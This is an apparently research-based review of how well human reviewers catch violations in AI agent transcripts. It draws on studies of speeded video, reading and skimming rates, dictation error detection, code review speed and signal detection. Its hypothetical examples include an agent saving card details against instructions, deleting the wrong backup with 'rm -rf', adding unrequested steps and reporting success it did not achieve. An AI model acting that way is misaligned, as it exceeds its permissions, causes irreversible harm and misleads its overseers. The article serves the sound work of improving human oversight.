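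That figure comes from *Facilitating or hindering learning* (Huang, Du and Yang, 2025) and is based on 37 comparisons of retention in 12 papers. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.58 to −0.24. On tests that asked people to apply what they had learned, which is closer to what a reviewer does, *g* was −0.50. The paper also reports a *g* of 0.59 for cognitive load, the mental effort of following the video, from nine comparisons. The average fast viewer therefore found the video more demanding than about 72% of normal-speed viewers did.

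The retention figure doesn't describe any particular speed, because Huang and colleagues pooled everything from 1.1x to 2.5x. Simple averages of the results they list, without weighting for sample size, show how much this hides. (Two comparisons with no stated speed are left out.)

| Speed | Comparisons | Average *g* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x–1.2x | 8 | −0.38 | −1.62 to 0.04 |
| 1.25x–1.4x | 7 | −0.12 | −0.44 to 0.51 |
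| 1.5x | 11 | −0.45 | −1.28 to 0.24 |
| 1.8x–2x | 7 | −0.71 | −1.79 to 0.14 |
| 2.5x | 2 | −0.85 | −0.92 to −0.78 |

The top row looks wrong, since speeding a video up by 10% or 20% should hardly matter. Two comparisons from a single experiment, entered as −1.62 and −1.17, account for nearly all of the row's average effect. Yet Huang and colleagues describe that experiment in their literature review as finding no significant effect. Without the two comparisons, the row's average is −0.04.

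The other meta-analysis, *Increasing Video Lecture Playback Speed Can Impair Test Performance*, covers 24 studies and estimates the loss in test performance at each speed. Moul (2025), in *Watching Videos At Higher Speeds May Save Time*, quotes its finding that the losses at 1.25x and 1.5x "were small and non-significant unless combined together". The cognitive scientist Marcus Pearce, in an article republished by ScienceAlert, translates the results into marks on a test with an average of 75% and a typical variation of 20 points. Playing the lecture at 1.5x would lower the average student's mark by 2 points (a *g* of about −0.1), and playing it at 2.5x would lower it by 17 (about −0.85). The two accounts differ on double speed, because Pearce describes the loss as moderate to large at 2x and above, and Moul only above 2x.

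### Why the conclusions differ

Researchers disagree partly about what counts as no effect. The averages and standard deviations in Murphy and colleagues' 2022 experiment imply a *g* of about −0.2 at 2x on the immediate test and −0.4 after a week. The one-week figure is almost identical to Huang and colleagues' pooled figure, but Murphy and colleagues report minimal costs while Huang and colleagues report a moderate loss.

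Many of the experiments have too few participants or too short a quiz to reliably detect a small loss in learning. Detecting a loss of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% probability takes nearly 400 people at each speed, and a loss of 0.1 takes almost 1,600. *The impact of lecture playback speeds on concentration and memory* (Merhavy, Bassett and colleagues, 2023) tested three cohorts of 31, 14 and 21 students. *Balancing speed and experience* (Yueh, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gave 313 adults a five-question quiz on an economics video. Those who watched at 1x averaged 2.98 correct answers, and those at 1.25x averaged 2.71. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations but narrowly missed statistical significance, so it counts as no reliable effect.

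On the other hand, published studies will exaggerate the loss if small studies that find no effect tend to stay unpublished. Huang and colleagues found signs of this publication bias for both retention and cognitive load.

The effect of speed also depends on the material. Huang and colleagues describe an experiment by Feng Xiaoyan in which 1.5x did no harm with easy material but significantly lowered retention with difficult material. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Does the Podcast Video Playback Speed Affect Comprehension for Novel Curriculum Delivery?*, tested 54 medical students on two videos and found a significant loss at 1.5x for only one. The evidence that captions reduce the loss is weaker. Huang and colleagues report almost no loss with captions (−0.02) and a small one without (−0.18), but these figures come from ten comparisons and their confidence intervals overlap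 heavily. When Rees and colleagues tested 468 soil science students with and without automatic captions, the captions made no difference. Scores held up to 1.5x and in some cases dropped slightly at 2x.

The 24-study analysis deserves more weight than Huang and colleagues' pooled estimate of −0.41. It has twice as many studies and gives separate estimates for different speeds, while their average combines speeds that are unlikely to have the same effect and includes at least one doubtful entry. Playing lectures at 1.5x probably reduces learning very little, while 2.5x reduces it a lot. The effect at 2x is less certain. A loss of half a standard deviation would fit Pearce's description, but students in Murphy and colleagues' and Rees's experiments lost less.

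### What a quiz score can say about review

A finding of no loss only means that fast viewers did as well as normal-speed viewers, who missed a lot themselves. In Murphy and colleagues' experiment, people who had watched nothing got 41% of the questions right, and people who had watched at 1x got 65%. If viewers who didn't take in a point answered as well as people who never saw the lecture, the 1x viewers took in only about 41% of the points they couldn't already answer (24 percentage points gained out of a possible 59), and the 2x viewers about 36%. Someone checking for one particular thing would presumably do better than someone trying to learn everything, but a 41% hit rate would be too low for a careful review.

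Watching a lecture at 2x is still better for learning than skipping a random half of it, because viewers learned almost nine tenths as much in half the time. It may not be better for finding violations, because there are good reasons to doubt that the hit rate would drop as little as quiz scores do.

Quizzes cover a lecture's main points. Chung and colleagues based their questions on the key information in a summary of each transcript, so details left out of the summary could not affect the score. Lecturers also tend to stress and repeat their main points, so a viewer who misses one may hear it again. The violation in the train booking appears only once, and a summary based on the agent's final message would leave it out.

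A quiz question also prompts people to recall a specific detail. If asked whether the agent left the box ticked, people might remember seeing a tick, but a reviewer has to notice it without being asked and realize that it conflicts with the instruction.

The lecture tests are even weaker evidence about things that appear only on screen. Of the 80 questions Murphy and colleagues wrote, 51 had answers that were only spoken, 28 had answers that were both spoken and shown, and one had an answer that was only shown. Slides stay up long enough to read at 2x, but the payment page in the booking session might not.

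### Do viewers know how much they took in?

Students in the 2022 experiment underestimated their immediate scores by 11 to 14 points at every speed. Those who watched twice at 2x expected to score ten points lower than those who watched once at 1x, but scored about the same. In the 2023 experiment with older and younger adults, Murphy and colleagues found that participants were more underconfident at higher speeds. On average, people seem to think fast playback lowers their quiz scores more than it does.

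Underestimating how much they learned would be a useful bias in reviewers, since it would make them more likely to rewind. But in the 2023 experiment, younger adults underestimated their scores by 11 points on average, with a standard deviation of 22. If those errors follow a bell curve, about three in ten overestimated their scores. Predicting a total score is also easier than knowing which points are missing, so a viewer can sense that a lecture went by too fast without knowing which sentence to go back to.

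People also don't necessarily watch at the speed they think is best. Of the 123 students who took the 2022 tests without watching the lectures, 42% said normal speed was best for learning, but only 15% said they usually watched lectures at that speed.

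## How fast can transcripts be read or skimmed?

Reviewers read a written transcript at their own pace, slowing down where something looks odd and skipping what looks dull. This makes reading speed harder to estimate than listening speed, but psychologists have measured it for more than a century, and the figure for prose is fairly well established.

### The ordinary pace

Brysbaert's meta-analysis puts the average silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words per minute (95% confidence interval 230 to 246). Fiction averages 260, and its shorter words can account for the difference. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words per minute, so one reviewer may need 70% more time than another for the same text.

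Many textbooks give 300 words per minute as the typical reading rate, partly because of a table that the eye-movement researcher Keith Rayner published in 1978, in which ten skilled readers averaged 308. The ten appear to have been students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who read short paragraphs for an experiment. Two larger studies from the same period, which Rayner also co-wrote, had found rates of 190 to 265. Even ordinary students may read faster than most people. In one comparison, university students averaged 248 words per minute and people outside the university averaged 218. Older adults and people reading in a second language also read more slowly.

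Most reading tests last only a minute or two, so Brysbaert checked whether they overstate the speed people can sustain. They don't seem to, since short tests gave more varied results than long ones but not faster speeds. People can probably read at around 238 words per minute for an hour, or about 14,000 words of prose.

### What the eyes do

Eyes don't glide along a line of text. They rest on one spot for about a fifth to a quarter of a second, which researchers call a *fixation*, and then jump to the next, a movement called a *saccade*. Readers take in text only during the fixations, and only a few letters at a time. Brysbaert quotes a rough calculation by the psychologist Mark Seidenberg, who assumes four fixations per second, seven letters seen clearly in each, and six characters per word including the space:

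4 × 60 × 7 / 6 = 280 words per minute.

*One page of text* (Strukelj and Niehorster, 2018) cites earlier findings that proficient readers of English skip about a third of words. The chance of skipping is around 76% for a word of one or two letters, 42% for a four-letter word and 5% for a word of nine or ten letters. Readers can do this because they partly see the next word before they get to it, and can often guess it. They sometimes guess wrong. For example, they tend to skip "the" even where the grammar rules it out. They skip less when the material is difficult, and college students reading scientific texts look at almost every word.

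Readers also go back over text they have already read. Strukelj and Niehorster tracked the eyes of 60 Swedish students and found that in normal reading about 23% of eye jumps went leftwards, not counting the sweep from the end of one line to the start of the next. Looking back seems to help, although speed-reading courses have treated it as a bad habit. In an analysis of 44 undergraduates by Jukka Hyönä and Anna-Mari Nurminen, reported in an article from the British Psychological Society, those who often glanced back at headings and key sentences understood more than those who read straight through, whether slowly or quickly. This doesn't prove that looking back improves comprehension, because better readers may simply do it more. However, in an experiment that Strukelj and Niehorster describe, comprehension fell when the screen masked each piece of text once people had read it.

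### Reading slowly, skimming and checking

The reading researcher Ronald Carver thought that people switch between five reading speeds: 138 words per minute to memorize, 200 to learn for a test, 300 to read normally, 450 to skim and 650 to scan for a particular word. Brysbaert finds no evidence for distinct speeds, apart from the difference between reading a text and scanning it. But people do change their pace when asked to, and Strukelj and Niehorster measured by how much.

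Each student read eight texts of 146 words, two for each of four instructions: read normally, read very thoroughly, skim while still trying to understand, or look for spelling mistakes. After each text, they answered five multiple-choice questions. The table converts the paper's logarithmic estimates into times, and then into words per minute for someone who normally reads at 238.

| Instruction | Time spent, compared with normal | Equivalent words per minute | Change in score out of 5 |
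|---|---|---|---|
| Read normally | 100% | 238 | – |
| Read thoroughly | 132% | 181 | +0.35 |
| Skim | 57% | 417 | −0.69 |
| Look for spelling mistakes | 129% | 185 | −0.72 |

In the last row, students who looked for spelling mistakes spent 29% longer on the page than in normal reading but understood as little as when they skimmed. Their eyes made shorter jumps, rested longer at each stop and slowed down more for rare words. Looking for one kind of fault evidently took attention away from the meaning, even though the students knew they would be asked about the content. A reviewer who checks a transcript only for forbidden commands may likewise lose track of what the agent is trying to do, and whether a command is a violation often depends on that.

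None of the texts actually contained a spelling mistake, so the experiment can't show how many the students would have caught.

### Why speed reading doesn't work

*So Much to Read, So Little Time*, a 2016 review by Rayner and four colleagues, concludes that readers trade speed against accuracy. Someone who reads about 250 words per minute is unlikely to reach 500 or 750 and understand the text as well as before. The eyes take in a limited number of letters at each stop and need time to move, so a speed-reading course can teach people to look at fewer words but not to take in many more at each stop. According to the review, the way to read faster without understanding less is to become better at the language, for instance by building a larger vocabulary.

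Around 1980, Marcel Just, Michael Masson and Patricia Carpenter compared graduates of a speed-reading course, who read at about 700 words per minute, with untrained people who skimmed at about 600 and others who read at their normal pace of roughly 250. The texts were easy magazine articles and harder ones from *Scientific American*. The speed readers did somewhat better than the skimmers on the gist of the easy articles. They did no better on details or on the harder texts, and the normal readers did better than both groups. Normal readers looked at about two thirds of the words, and the other two groups looked at about one third. The fast readers generally couldn't answer a question about a detail unless their eyes had landed on or close to it.

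So the course had taught people to skim, and to get slightly more of the gist when they did. The last finding matters most for a reviewer, because if `save_card=true` is among the two thirds of the words that a fast reader skips, there is no sign that training would help the reader catch it.

Some apps flash words one after another at the same spot on the screen, so that people can read faster without moving their eyes. This method is called *rapid serial visual presentation*. Masson tested it in 1983 at 600 words per minute and found that comprehension was worse than with ordinary skimming at the same rate. Adding a pause after each sentence made comprehension as good as with skimming, but no better. These results suggest that eye movements aren't what limits reading speed. Readers apparently need a moment at the end of a sentence to put its words together, as listeners do when speech is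 played too fast.

*Effects of reading span and textual coherence on rapid-sequential reading* (Chen, 1986) compared flashed words with ordinary pages at 300 and 600 words per minute. Some readers saw the sentences in their proper order and others saw them scrambled. At 600, people remembered less of both the meaning and the wording. But the proper order helped them about as reliably at 600 as at 300, which suggests that they were still connecting the sentences. This is slightly worrying for review, because a fast reader could come away with a connected story and not notice how much of the content is missing.

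A fixed display rate also gives every word about the same time, which isn't how people read. In *Paradigms and Processes in Reading Comprehension* (Just, Carpenter and Woolley, 1982), readers who pressed a button to see each next word lingered on long and rare words, much as their eyes do on a normal page. At 600 words per minute, a flashed display shows "the" and `save_card=true` for a tenth of a second each, and the reader can't look back at either. Watching an agent's log scroll past in real time is a milder version of the same problem, because the reader doesn't control the pace.

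### What skimmers remember

Unlike speed readers, most skimmers admit that they skip text, and they hope to skip only the less important parts. For a long time there was little evidence that they could. Masson had people go through texts of 400 to 1,000 words at different rates and then judge statements about them. At faster rates, their memory for important points declined about as much as their memory for unimportant details and inferences.

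Duggan and Payne (2009), in *Text Skimming*, thought the earlier texts had been too short to give skimmers much to choose from, and they wanted a fairer comparison. A reader with half the time needed for a text can either skim all of it or read half of it properly, so they compared those two options. Each of 32 students skimmed one article and read half of another at normal speed. The articles, on hypnosis and attention deficit disorder, were each a little over 3,000 words long and divided into 11 titled pages. Students had just over five minutes per article, so getting through a whole one would have required a speed of 600 words per minute. They then judged 54 statements as true or false. The statements covered important ideas, minor details, and conclusions that a reader could draw from the text.

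| Statements about | True ones accepted after skimming | True ones accepted after reading half | False ones accepted after skimming | False ones accepted after reading half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important ideas | 83% | 67% | 28% | 29% |
| Minor details | 70% | 61% | 40% | 32% |
| Inferences | 77% | 68% | 31% | 27% |

Duggan and Payne combined the rates for true and false statements into a single measure called *d′* (d-prime):

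*d′* = *z*(true statements accepted) − *z*(false statements accepted),

where *z* turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A *d′* of 0 is guessing. For important ideas, the average *d′* was 1.67 after skimming and 1.13 after reading half, a clear advantage for skimming. For minor details it was 0.92 against 0.86, and for inferences 1.38 against 1.21, and neither difference was statistically significant.

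People who read half the article had to guess on about half of the statements, because they had never seen the other half. Skimming the whole article still gave no reliable advantage over reading half of it, either on minor details or on inferences. A violation in a transcript will often look like a minor detail, and recognizing it can also take an inference, because the reviewer has to connect a command with an instruction many pages earlier.

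Skimmers were also more likely to answer "true". They accepted 40% of the false statements about details, compared with 32% for people who had read half. A reviewer with the same tendency would agree too readily that the agent did what it said. However, Duggan and Payne ran three more versions of the experiment and found the tendency reliably in only one.

When students were asked which of the 11 pages a statement came from, they picked the right one about a quarter of the time and were off by more than two pages on average, whether or not they had skimmed. A reviewer who vaguely remembers something odd about a payment would therefore do better to search the transcript for it than to page back through it.

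### How skimmers choose what to skip

Duggan and Payne explain skimming by *satisficing*, or settling for good enough. On their account, people read a paragraph until the amount they are learning from it drops below some threshold, then jump to the start of the next one.

In their second experiment, another 32 students skimmed while a camera tracked their eyes. The students spent more time on the first half of a paragraph than on the second, more on the top of a page than on the bottom, and more on early pages than on late ones. This works for articles because writers tend to put the main points first. However, students in the same experiment who could see only the first half of every paragraph, or only the second half, did not do significantly worse than skimmers who chose what to read. Much of the benefit of skimming may therefore come from spreading one's reading over the whole text rather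 than from picking out the important parts. Duggan and Payne later analysed the same eye movements in more detail in *Skim reading by satisficing*. They found, however, that readers did direct their attention to the most important information and that this improved their memory of the text.

Either way, the method suits articles better than transcripts, because an agent's violations don't come in opening sentences. In the train booking, the violation is in the seventh of eight steps, at the end of a command that begins like any other payment. A reviewer who has just learned nothing from a list of fourteen trains has reason to raise the threshold and move faster just before the violation.

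Time pressure may also lead reviewers to focus on the wrong parts of a transcript. In *Adaptive browsing*, Wilkinson, Reader and Payne (2012) found that learners with less time spent more of it on the easier texts, while learners with more demanding goals shifted towards the harder ones. In an agent's transcript, the easy text is the agent's own commentary, so a hurried reviewer may focus on the agent's claims of success and neglect the commands that would show whether those claims are true. A more demanding task, such as listing every setting the agent changed, might shift the reviewer's attention back to the commands.

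Layout also affects how well skimming works. When Duggan and Payne arranged the pages in a hierarchy, so that readers had to go up a level to move between topics, skimming lost its advantage for important ideas. The advantage returned when the pages were linked directly. A transcript viewer that hides each command output behind its own button might similarly reduce the benefit of skimming.

### Do listening and reading share one limit?

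Kuperman and colleagues found that reading and listening speeds match closely, which suggests a shared limit. Carver had reached a similar view decades earlier. He gave people 100-word passages at rates from roughly 80 to 500 words per minute, some to hear and some to read, and calculated how many of the passage's thoughts they understood per minute. For both listening and reading, that number was highest when the passages were presented at 300 words per minute.

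Two other findings support the idea that language processing limits reading speed. Brysbaert reports that reading speeds in other languages can be predicted fairly well from how many words each language needs to express the same message, as if people took in ideas at a similar rate in every language. Flashing words at one spot, which removes most of the need for eye movements, did not let people understand more than skimmers do at the same speed.

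The match between the two rates could still be partly a coincidence. Seidenberg calculated 280 words per minute from facts about the eyes, without assuming anything about language. In a 1966 study, Jester and Travers found that the best rate was 300 words per minute for reading but only 200 for listening. People can also read faster than the pace they choose. In the two larger studies from the 1970s that Rayner co-wrote, readers sped up when the experimenters rewarded them for it, and they lost little comprehension.

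More importantly for review, readers can skip and go back. A shared limit would restrict how fast they can process the words they read, but not necessarily how many pages they get through. The evidence most plausibly suggests that most people start skipping some of the text at around 300 words per minute. A reviewer who reports getting through a transcript at 600 words per minute has therefore probably read only about half of it, so it is useful to find out which parts they skipped.

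### Unpredictable text takes longer

All these rates come from connected prose, where each word helps the reader to guess the next. Linguists measure how well such a guess works with *surprisal*:

surprisal = −log₂ (probability of the word, given what came before),

with the result in bits. A word that the reader was sure to expect has a surprisal of 0. At a probability of one half it has 1 bit, at one quarter 2 bits, and at one in a thousand about 10. After "the agent entered the card number and clicked", the word "pay" has a low surprisal and "delete" a high one. Nathaniel Smith and Roger Levy found in 2013 that reading time rises roughly in proportion to surprisal, so each halving of a word's probability costs the reader about the same extra time.

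Agent transcripts are full of strings that readers can't predict. An identifier such as `9f3c71ae` has eight characters, each with 16 possible values. If the characters are random, each carries 4 bits of information and the whole string carries 32. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English prose carries about one bit per letter, so the identifier carries as much information as five or six ordinary words. Readers usually spend less time on it than on that many words, because they recognize it as an identifier and move on. This does no harm if the identifier is correct, but they can miss a wrong one.

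However, code is in many ways more predictable than English. Abram Hindle and colleagues showed this in 2012 with simple statistical models that predict each word or symbol from the few before it. Programmers often repeat the same constructions, and logs can repeat one line hundreds of times, so a reviewer can read this material quickly. But average predictability doesn't show how unevenly the information is distributed. A long, predictable command may contain one file name or number that determines whether it is a violation.

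Programmers also read code out of order. Teresa Busjahn and colleagues (2015) tracked the eyes of beginners and professional programmers as they read short Java programs. The beginners moved less steadily from left to right and top to bottom through code than through ordinary text, and the professionals moved through code less steadily still. Programmers jump between the place where a program defines something and the places where it uses it. Transcript reviewers have to jump in the same way between the instruction, a command and its output. Words per minute is a poor measure of this kind of reading because much of the time is spent moving around and rereading. The participants were also trying to understand short programs, and checking code for defects is an additional task with slower reading rates.

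### One wrong digit

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the backup of 13 November from a test server and keep all the others. Forty pages into the transcript, the agent issues this command:

`rm -rf /srv/staging/backups/2026-11-18`

The agent has deleted the wrong backup. The command `rm` deletes files, `r` extends the deletion to everything inside the folder, and `f` skips the confirmation prompt. The rest is the *path*, the folder's location.

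This command is 38 characters long. At seven characters per fixation and four fixations per second, a reader needs about 1.4 seconds just to look across it. Working out what it does or going back to the instruction takes additional time. An estimate based on word count would be only about 0.8 seconds, because a word counter treats the command as three words, read at 238 words per minute.

Whether a reviewer notices the wrong last digit depends on what they expect to see there. A reviewer who clearly remembers the 13th and trusts the agent to follow instructions might give a 91% chance to a final 3 and 1% to each of the other nine digits. The 8 then has a surprisal of 6.6 bits, compared with 0.14 for the 3, and this reviewer will probably notice it if they look at it. For a reviewer who remembers only that the backup was from the middle of November, all ten digits are equally likely. The 8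 then has a surprisal of 3.3 bits, the same as the 3 would have had, so the command looks normal to this reviewer however slowly they read it.

The following lines don't help, because a successful `rm` prints nothing and an agent that has mixed up the dates will probably report that it deleted the backup of 13 November.

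## Do people notice errors in what they understand?

A reviewer can read every character of a wrong date, understand the command and still not notice the error. The closest direct tests of how often this happens come from research on dictation. When people dictate a message to a phone, speech recognition software gets some of the words wrong. People who can't look at the screen have to catch these mistakes while a synthetic voice reads the text back. Like session reviewers, they know what should be there and have to notice any errors.

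### Checking by ear

*Identifying speech input errors through audio-only interaction* (Hong and Findlater, 2018) reports four such experiments. In the first, 24 people dictated 60 phrases of up to ten words each and heard the result at 175 words per minute. A tablet showed them the correct phrase while they listened. They found 44% of the errors, and about a fifth of the errors they reported weren't errors.

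In the second experiment, the researchers analysed the answers of 52 people who listened to phrases from the first experiment at 100, 200 and 300 words per minute, with and without short pauses between words. Across the nine combinations of speed and pause, listeners found between 48% and 67% of the errors. They found significantly fewer at 300 than at the other two speeds, but did no better at 100 than at 200. Some of the extra misses at 300 were probably mishearing, because 300 words per minute is about the fastest synthetic speech the average volunteer can understand. Mishearing can't easily explain the misses at 100 and 200, which are comfortable speeds.

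Pauses between words helped, even when they lasted only one millisecond, apparently because they made the synthesizer pronounce each word separately instead of running them together. These one-millisecond pauses also made the clips about 45% longer. Playing every clip twice did not help 30 other listeners. At the same speed, people hear the same sounds the second time and bring the same expectations to them.

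Hong, Vaing and colleagues (2020) used a more realistic task in *Reviewing Speech Input with Audio*. Twelve blind screen-reader users and 12 sighted people made up their own messages in response to 30 prompts, such as asking a sick housemate whether he needed anything from the shops. They then heard each message once, at 175 words per minute with the screen blank, and described any difference from what they had said. Blind participants identified 42% of the errors and sighted participants 38%, which is not a significant difference.

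The study had 12 people in each group, so it could only have detected a large difference. The blind participants' average age was also 50, compared with 22 for the sighted participants. Still, the blind participants' long experience with synthetic speech gave them no clear advantage in checking it at an ordinary speed, even though such experience lets some blind listeners follow it at extreme speeds.

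Three further prompts called for longer answers, which averaged 53 words instead of 23. Participants identified 25% of the errors in these, compared with 40% in the short messages. Hong and colleagues call this comparison exploratory because the long messages were few, always came last, and contained more software mistakes. But it is consistent with what participants reported. One remembered hearing mistakes at the beginning and the end, while "anything in the middle was fuzzy".

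| Study | People | Words per minute | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Findlater, first experiment | 24 | 175 | 44% |
| Hong and Findlater, second experiment | 52 | 100–300 | 48–67% |
| Hong and colleagues, short messages | 24 | 175 | 40% |
| Hong and colleagues, long messages | 24 | 175 | 25% |
| Nowrin and Vertanen | 48 | 140–200 | 49% |

The last row is from Nowrin and Vertanen (2024), *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*. Participants first said whether a sentence contained any error, then marked where it was. They answered the first question correctly 80% of the time at 200 words per minute and 76% at 140 (and 85% when only the sentences the software was unsure about were slowed). The difference between 200 and 140 was again not significant. This is compatible with the earlier finding that slow speech helps, although Nowrin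 and Vertanen contrast the two. Slowing speech from 300 to 200 words per minute helped in 2018, but slowing it below 200 has not reliably helped in either study.

Participants in the 2020 study greatly overestimated how many errors they had found. For more than 96% of the short messages, they said they were certain or very certain that they had found every error. They had found 37% of the errors when they were very certain and 46% when they were certain. A reviewer's confidence that they checked a session thoroughly may therefore be very weak evidence that the session has no violations.

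### How far this carries over to violations

Many recognition errors are nearly impossible to hear. If the software writes "site" for "sight", the synthetic voice still says what the speaker said. Hong and colleagues sorted the errors by sound and found that participants identified 37% of those that sounded like the original words and 45% of the others. People therefore missed more than half of the errors they could have heard. The 45% figure is the better guide to violations, because a wrong date read aloud sounds different from the right one.

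In other ways, these listeners had an easier task than a session reviewer. They had just composed the message, or had the correct phrase in front of them, and each clip lasted only seconds. Errors were also common, with about a third of the phrases in the 2018 experiments containing at least one. But a reviewer can usually replay a doubtful passage, and deleting the wrong backup may stand out more than a missing "the" because it matters more. The studies therefore don't give a detection rate for violations, but they do show that someone can understand a passage, know what it should contain, look for discrepancies and still miss about half of them.

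Extra words were especially hard to catch. Participants in the 2020 study identified 59% of the errors where the software dropped a word and 18% of those where it added one. In Nowrin and Vertanen's study, the figures were 62% and 2%, although added words were also more awkward to mark on their screen. These experiments can't establish whether the same holds for actions, but if it does, a reviewer would more easily miss a step the agent added than one it left out. That would be a problem because taking an unrequested step is a common way for an agent to exceed its permissions.

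### How understanding hides errors

In 1981 the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. They had read the question aloud, so they hadn't misread the name. When the question named Nixon instead, people noticed. Psychologists call this kind of oversight the *Moses illusion*, and it occurs with many other questions in which the wrong word is close in meaning to the right one.

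Lynne Reder and Gail Kusbit tested several explanations in 1991 and favoured *partial matching*, the idea that people compare what they read with what they remember and accept it if the two are similar enough. Moses and Noah are both men from the Old Testament whose stories involve God and water, and the rest of the question fits Noah. Participants missed many of the distortions even when they had been told to look for them.

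People are also more likely to miss a wrong word when it fits the story. Stephen Barton and Anthony Sanford had people read about an air crash on a border and asked where the survivors should be buried. Many readers suggested a place without objecting that survivors are alive. Readers were much more likely to object when the accident was a bicycle crash, presumably because a bicycle crash is less likely to make people think of burials. In the train booking, `save_card=true` appears inside a payment command, where a reader expects to see something about a card.

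Listeners repair what they hear in a similar way. In 1970, Richard Warren replaced one speech sound in a recorded sentence with a cough. Of 20 listeners, 19 said no sound was missing, and the other identified the wrong sound. William Marslen-Wilson and Alan Welsh later had people listen to a passage containing mispronounced words and repeat it aloud as they heard it. The listeners often said the correct word without hesitating, especially when the context made it predictable.

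People need this ability to follow a conversation in a noisy room. It is probably also how they keep up with fast speech, because they can fill in from context what they don't have time to hear. A good comprehension score at 2x may therefore partly measure how well someone guesses, and people who guess from context will fill in the word that should have been there instead of the one that was. Most experiments on semantic illusions weren't designed to vary speed, so this is only a plausible inference.

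Proofreaders can adjust to the kind of error they are looking for, up to a point. In 2014, Elizabeth Schotter and colleagues tracked people's eye movements as they checked sentences either for misspellings that produced non-words, such as "trcak" for "track", or for misspellings that produced the wrong real word, such as "trial" for "trail". Readers paid more attention to how well each word fitted its context only when they were looking for wrong real words, which they could detect only from the context. A reviewer can adjust in this way if they know a specific rule, such as that the agent must not store card details, but not if their only instruction is to look for "anything wrong".

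People can also miss errors because they know a text too well. Meredyth Daneman and Murray Stainton found in 1993 that students caught fewer errors in their own essays than in someone else's. A reviewer who wrote the agent's instruction and has a clear idea of how the task should go might miss errors in a similar way. But that clear idea also makes a wrong digit surprising, as with the backup of 13 November, so someone unfamiliar with the task wouldn't necessarily do better.

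### How fast programmers check code

Software engineers have studied the speed of checking more directly than psychologists have. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two datasets, of 371 and 246 programs, from the Personal Software Process. This is a training method in which programmers review their own designs and code and record the defects they find. Programmers who reviewed faster removed a smaller share of the defects, even after the analysis allowed for differences in ability. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, reviews found nearly two thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which also uses data from courses in this method, reports that design reviews caught 53% of the defects introduced during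 design.

At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour, a reviewer spends 18 seconds on each line. If an average line counts as six words, that is 20 words per minute, or about a twelfth of the normal reading speed for prose. At this pace, programmers who had written the code still missed close to half of the defects.

These programmers worked at their own speed, so the link between speed and defects found may not be entirely causal. A conscientious person might both work slowly and check well, and adjusting for ability only partly corrects for that. Finding many defects can also make a review take longer, if the reviewer stops to record each one. Researchers learn of a missed defect only if something later exposes it, such as a failed test, so reviewers probably find a somewhat smaller share of defects than reported.

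*The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, an AgileConnection article by a vendor of code review software, recommends a looser limit based on a study of reviews at the technology company Cisco. It advises going no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, or about 7 to 9 seconds a line, and reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. The limit on length is based on the finding that reviewers recorded far fewer defects per thousand lines when a change exceeded 200 lines. But long changes may contain fewer defects per line to begin with, for instance if much of the code is routine. The article doesn't explain its statistical methods, and the vendor has a commercial interest in the subject, so these figures are weaker evidence than Kemerer and Paulk's.

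Neither limit applies directly to agent transcripts. A code reviewer has to work out how each line interacts with others and what it will do with untested inputs. Someone reviewing a session can see what a command did, or at least what it printed, and often only has to compare that with a short list of rules. Checking `save_card=true` against an instruction shouldn't take 18 seconds. But when an agent writes a long program as part of its task, a reviewer who wants to know what the program does should expect to go about as slowly as a code reviewer.

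### Hits, false alarms and the threshold for flagging

Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 passages from agent transcripts, 10 of which contain a violation. With a hit rate of 50%, the reviewer catches 5. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the reviewer also flags about 50 of the 990 harmless passages. Only about one flagged passage in eleven contains a violation, so a colleague who follows up the flags will spend most of the time on harmless passages.

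*Signal detection theory* separates two reasons for a result like this. It assumes that each passage gives the reviewer some degree of suspicion. Harmless passages cause less on average and violations more, but both vary, and the two bell curves overlap. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds some threshold. The distance between the curves, measured in standard deviations, is the same *d′* that Duggan and Payne used to score skimmers:

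*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate).

In the example, *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(5%) is −1.64, so *d′* is 1.64. If a reviewer lowers the threshold while *d′* stays the same, they catch more violations but also raise more false alarms. To improve one rate without worsening the other, the reviewer needs a higher *d′*, which means getting better at telling violations from harmless passages.

| Reviewer | *d′* | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Violations caught | False alarms |
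|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to flag | 1.64 | 25% | 1% | 2 or 3 | 10 |
| As in the example | 1.64 | 50% | 5% | 5 | 50 |
| Quick to flag | 1.64 | 80% | 21% | 8 | 209 |
| Better at telling them apart | 2.49 | 80% | 5% | 8 | 50 |

If reviewers find fewer violations at 2x speed, they may be noticing less or just flagging less of what they notice. A study that reports only hit rates doesn't show which. Overall accuracy is even less informative, because a listener who notices nothing will still be right about every phrase that has no error. Many of the phrases in Hong and Findlater's first experiment had none. Native speakers in a quiet room correctly judged whether a phrase contained an error 90% of the time, while participants found 44% of the individual errors.

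Rare violations make accuracy an actively harmful target. A reviewer who wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible should flag a passage only if it is more likely than not to contain a violation. When one passage in 100 does, the suspicion it arouses has to be at least 99 times as probable for a violation as for a harmless passage. In the standard version of the theory, where both curves have the same width, this puts the threshold *c*, measured from the midpoint between the curves, at

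*c* = ln(99) / *d′* = 4.6 / 1.64 = 2.8 standard deviations.

The hit rate is then the part of the violation curve above that point, between 2% and 3%. This reviewer would judge about 99% of the passages correctly but catch almost no violations. The reviewer in the example is far more useful, despite making about 55 wrong decisions in 1,000 instead of about 10. That reviewer's threshold makes sense if missing a violation is about 26 times as bad as raising a false alarm, and a company could reasonably set the ratio higher.

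### When violations are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the *prevalence effect*. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools among cluttered objects, in a simplified version of airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. When tools were rarer, they also gave up sooner on images without one.

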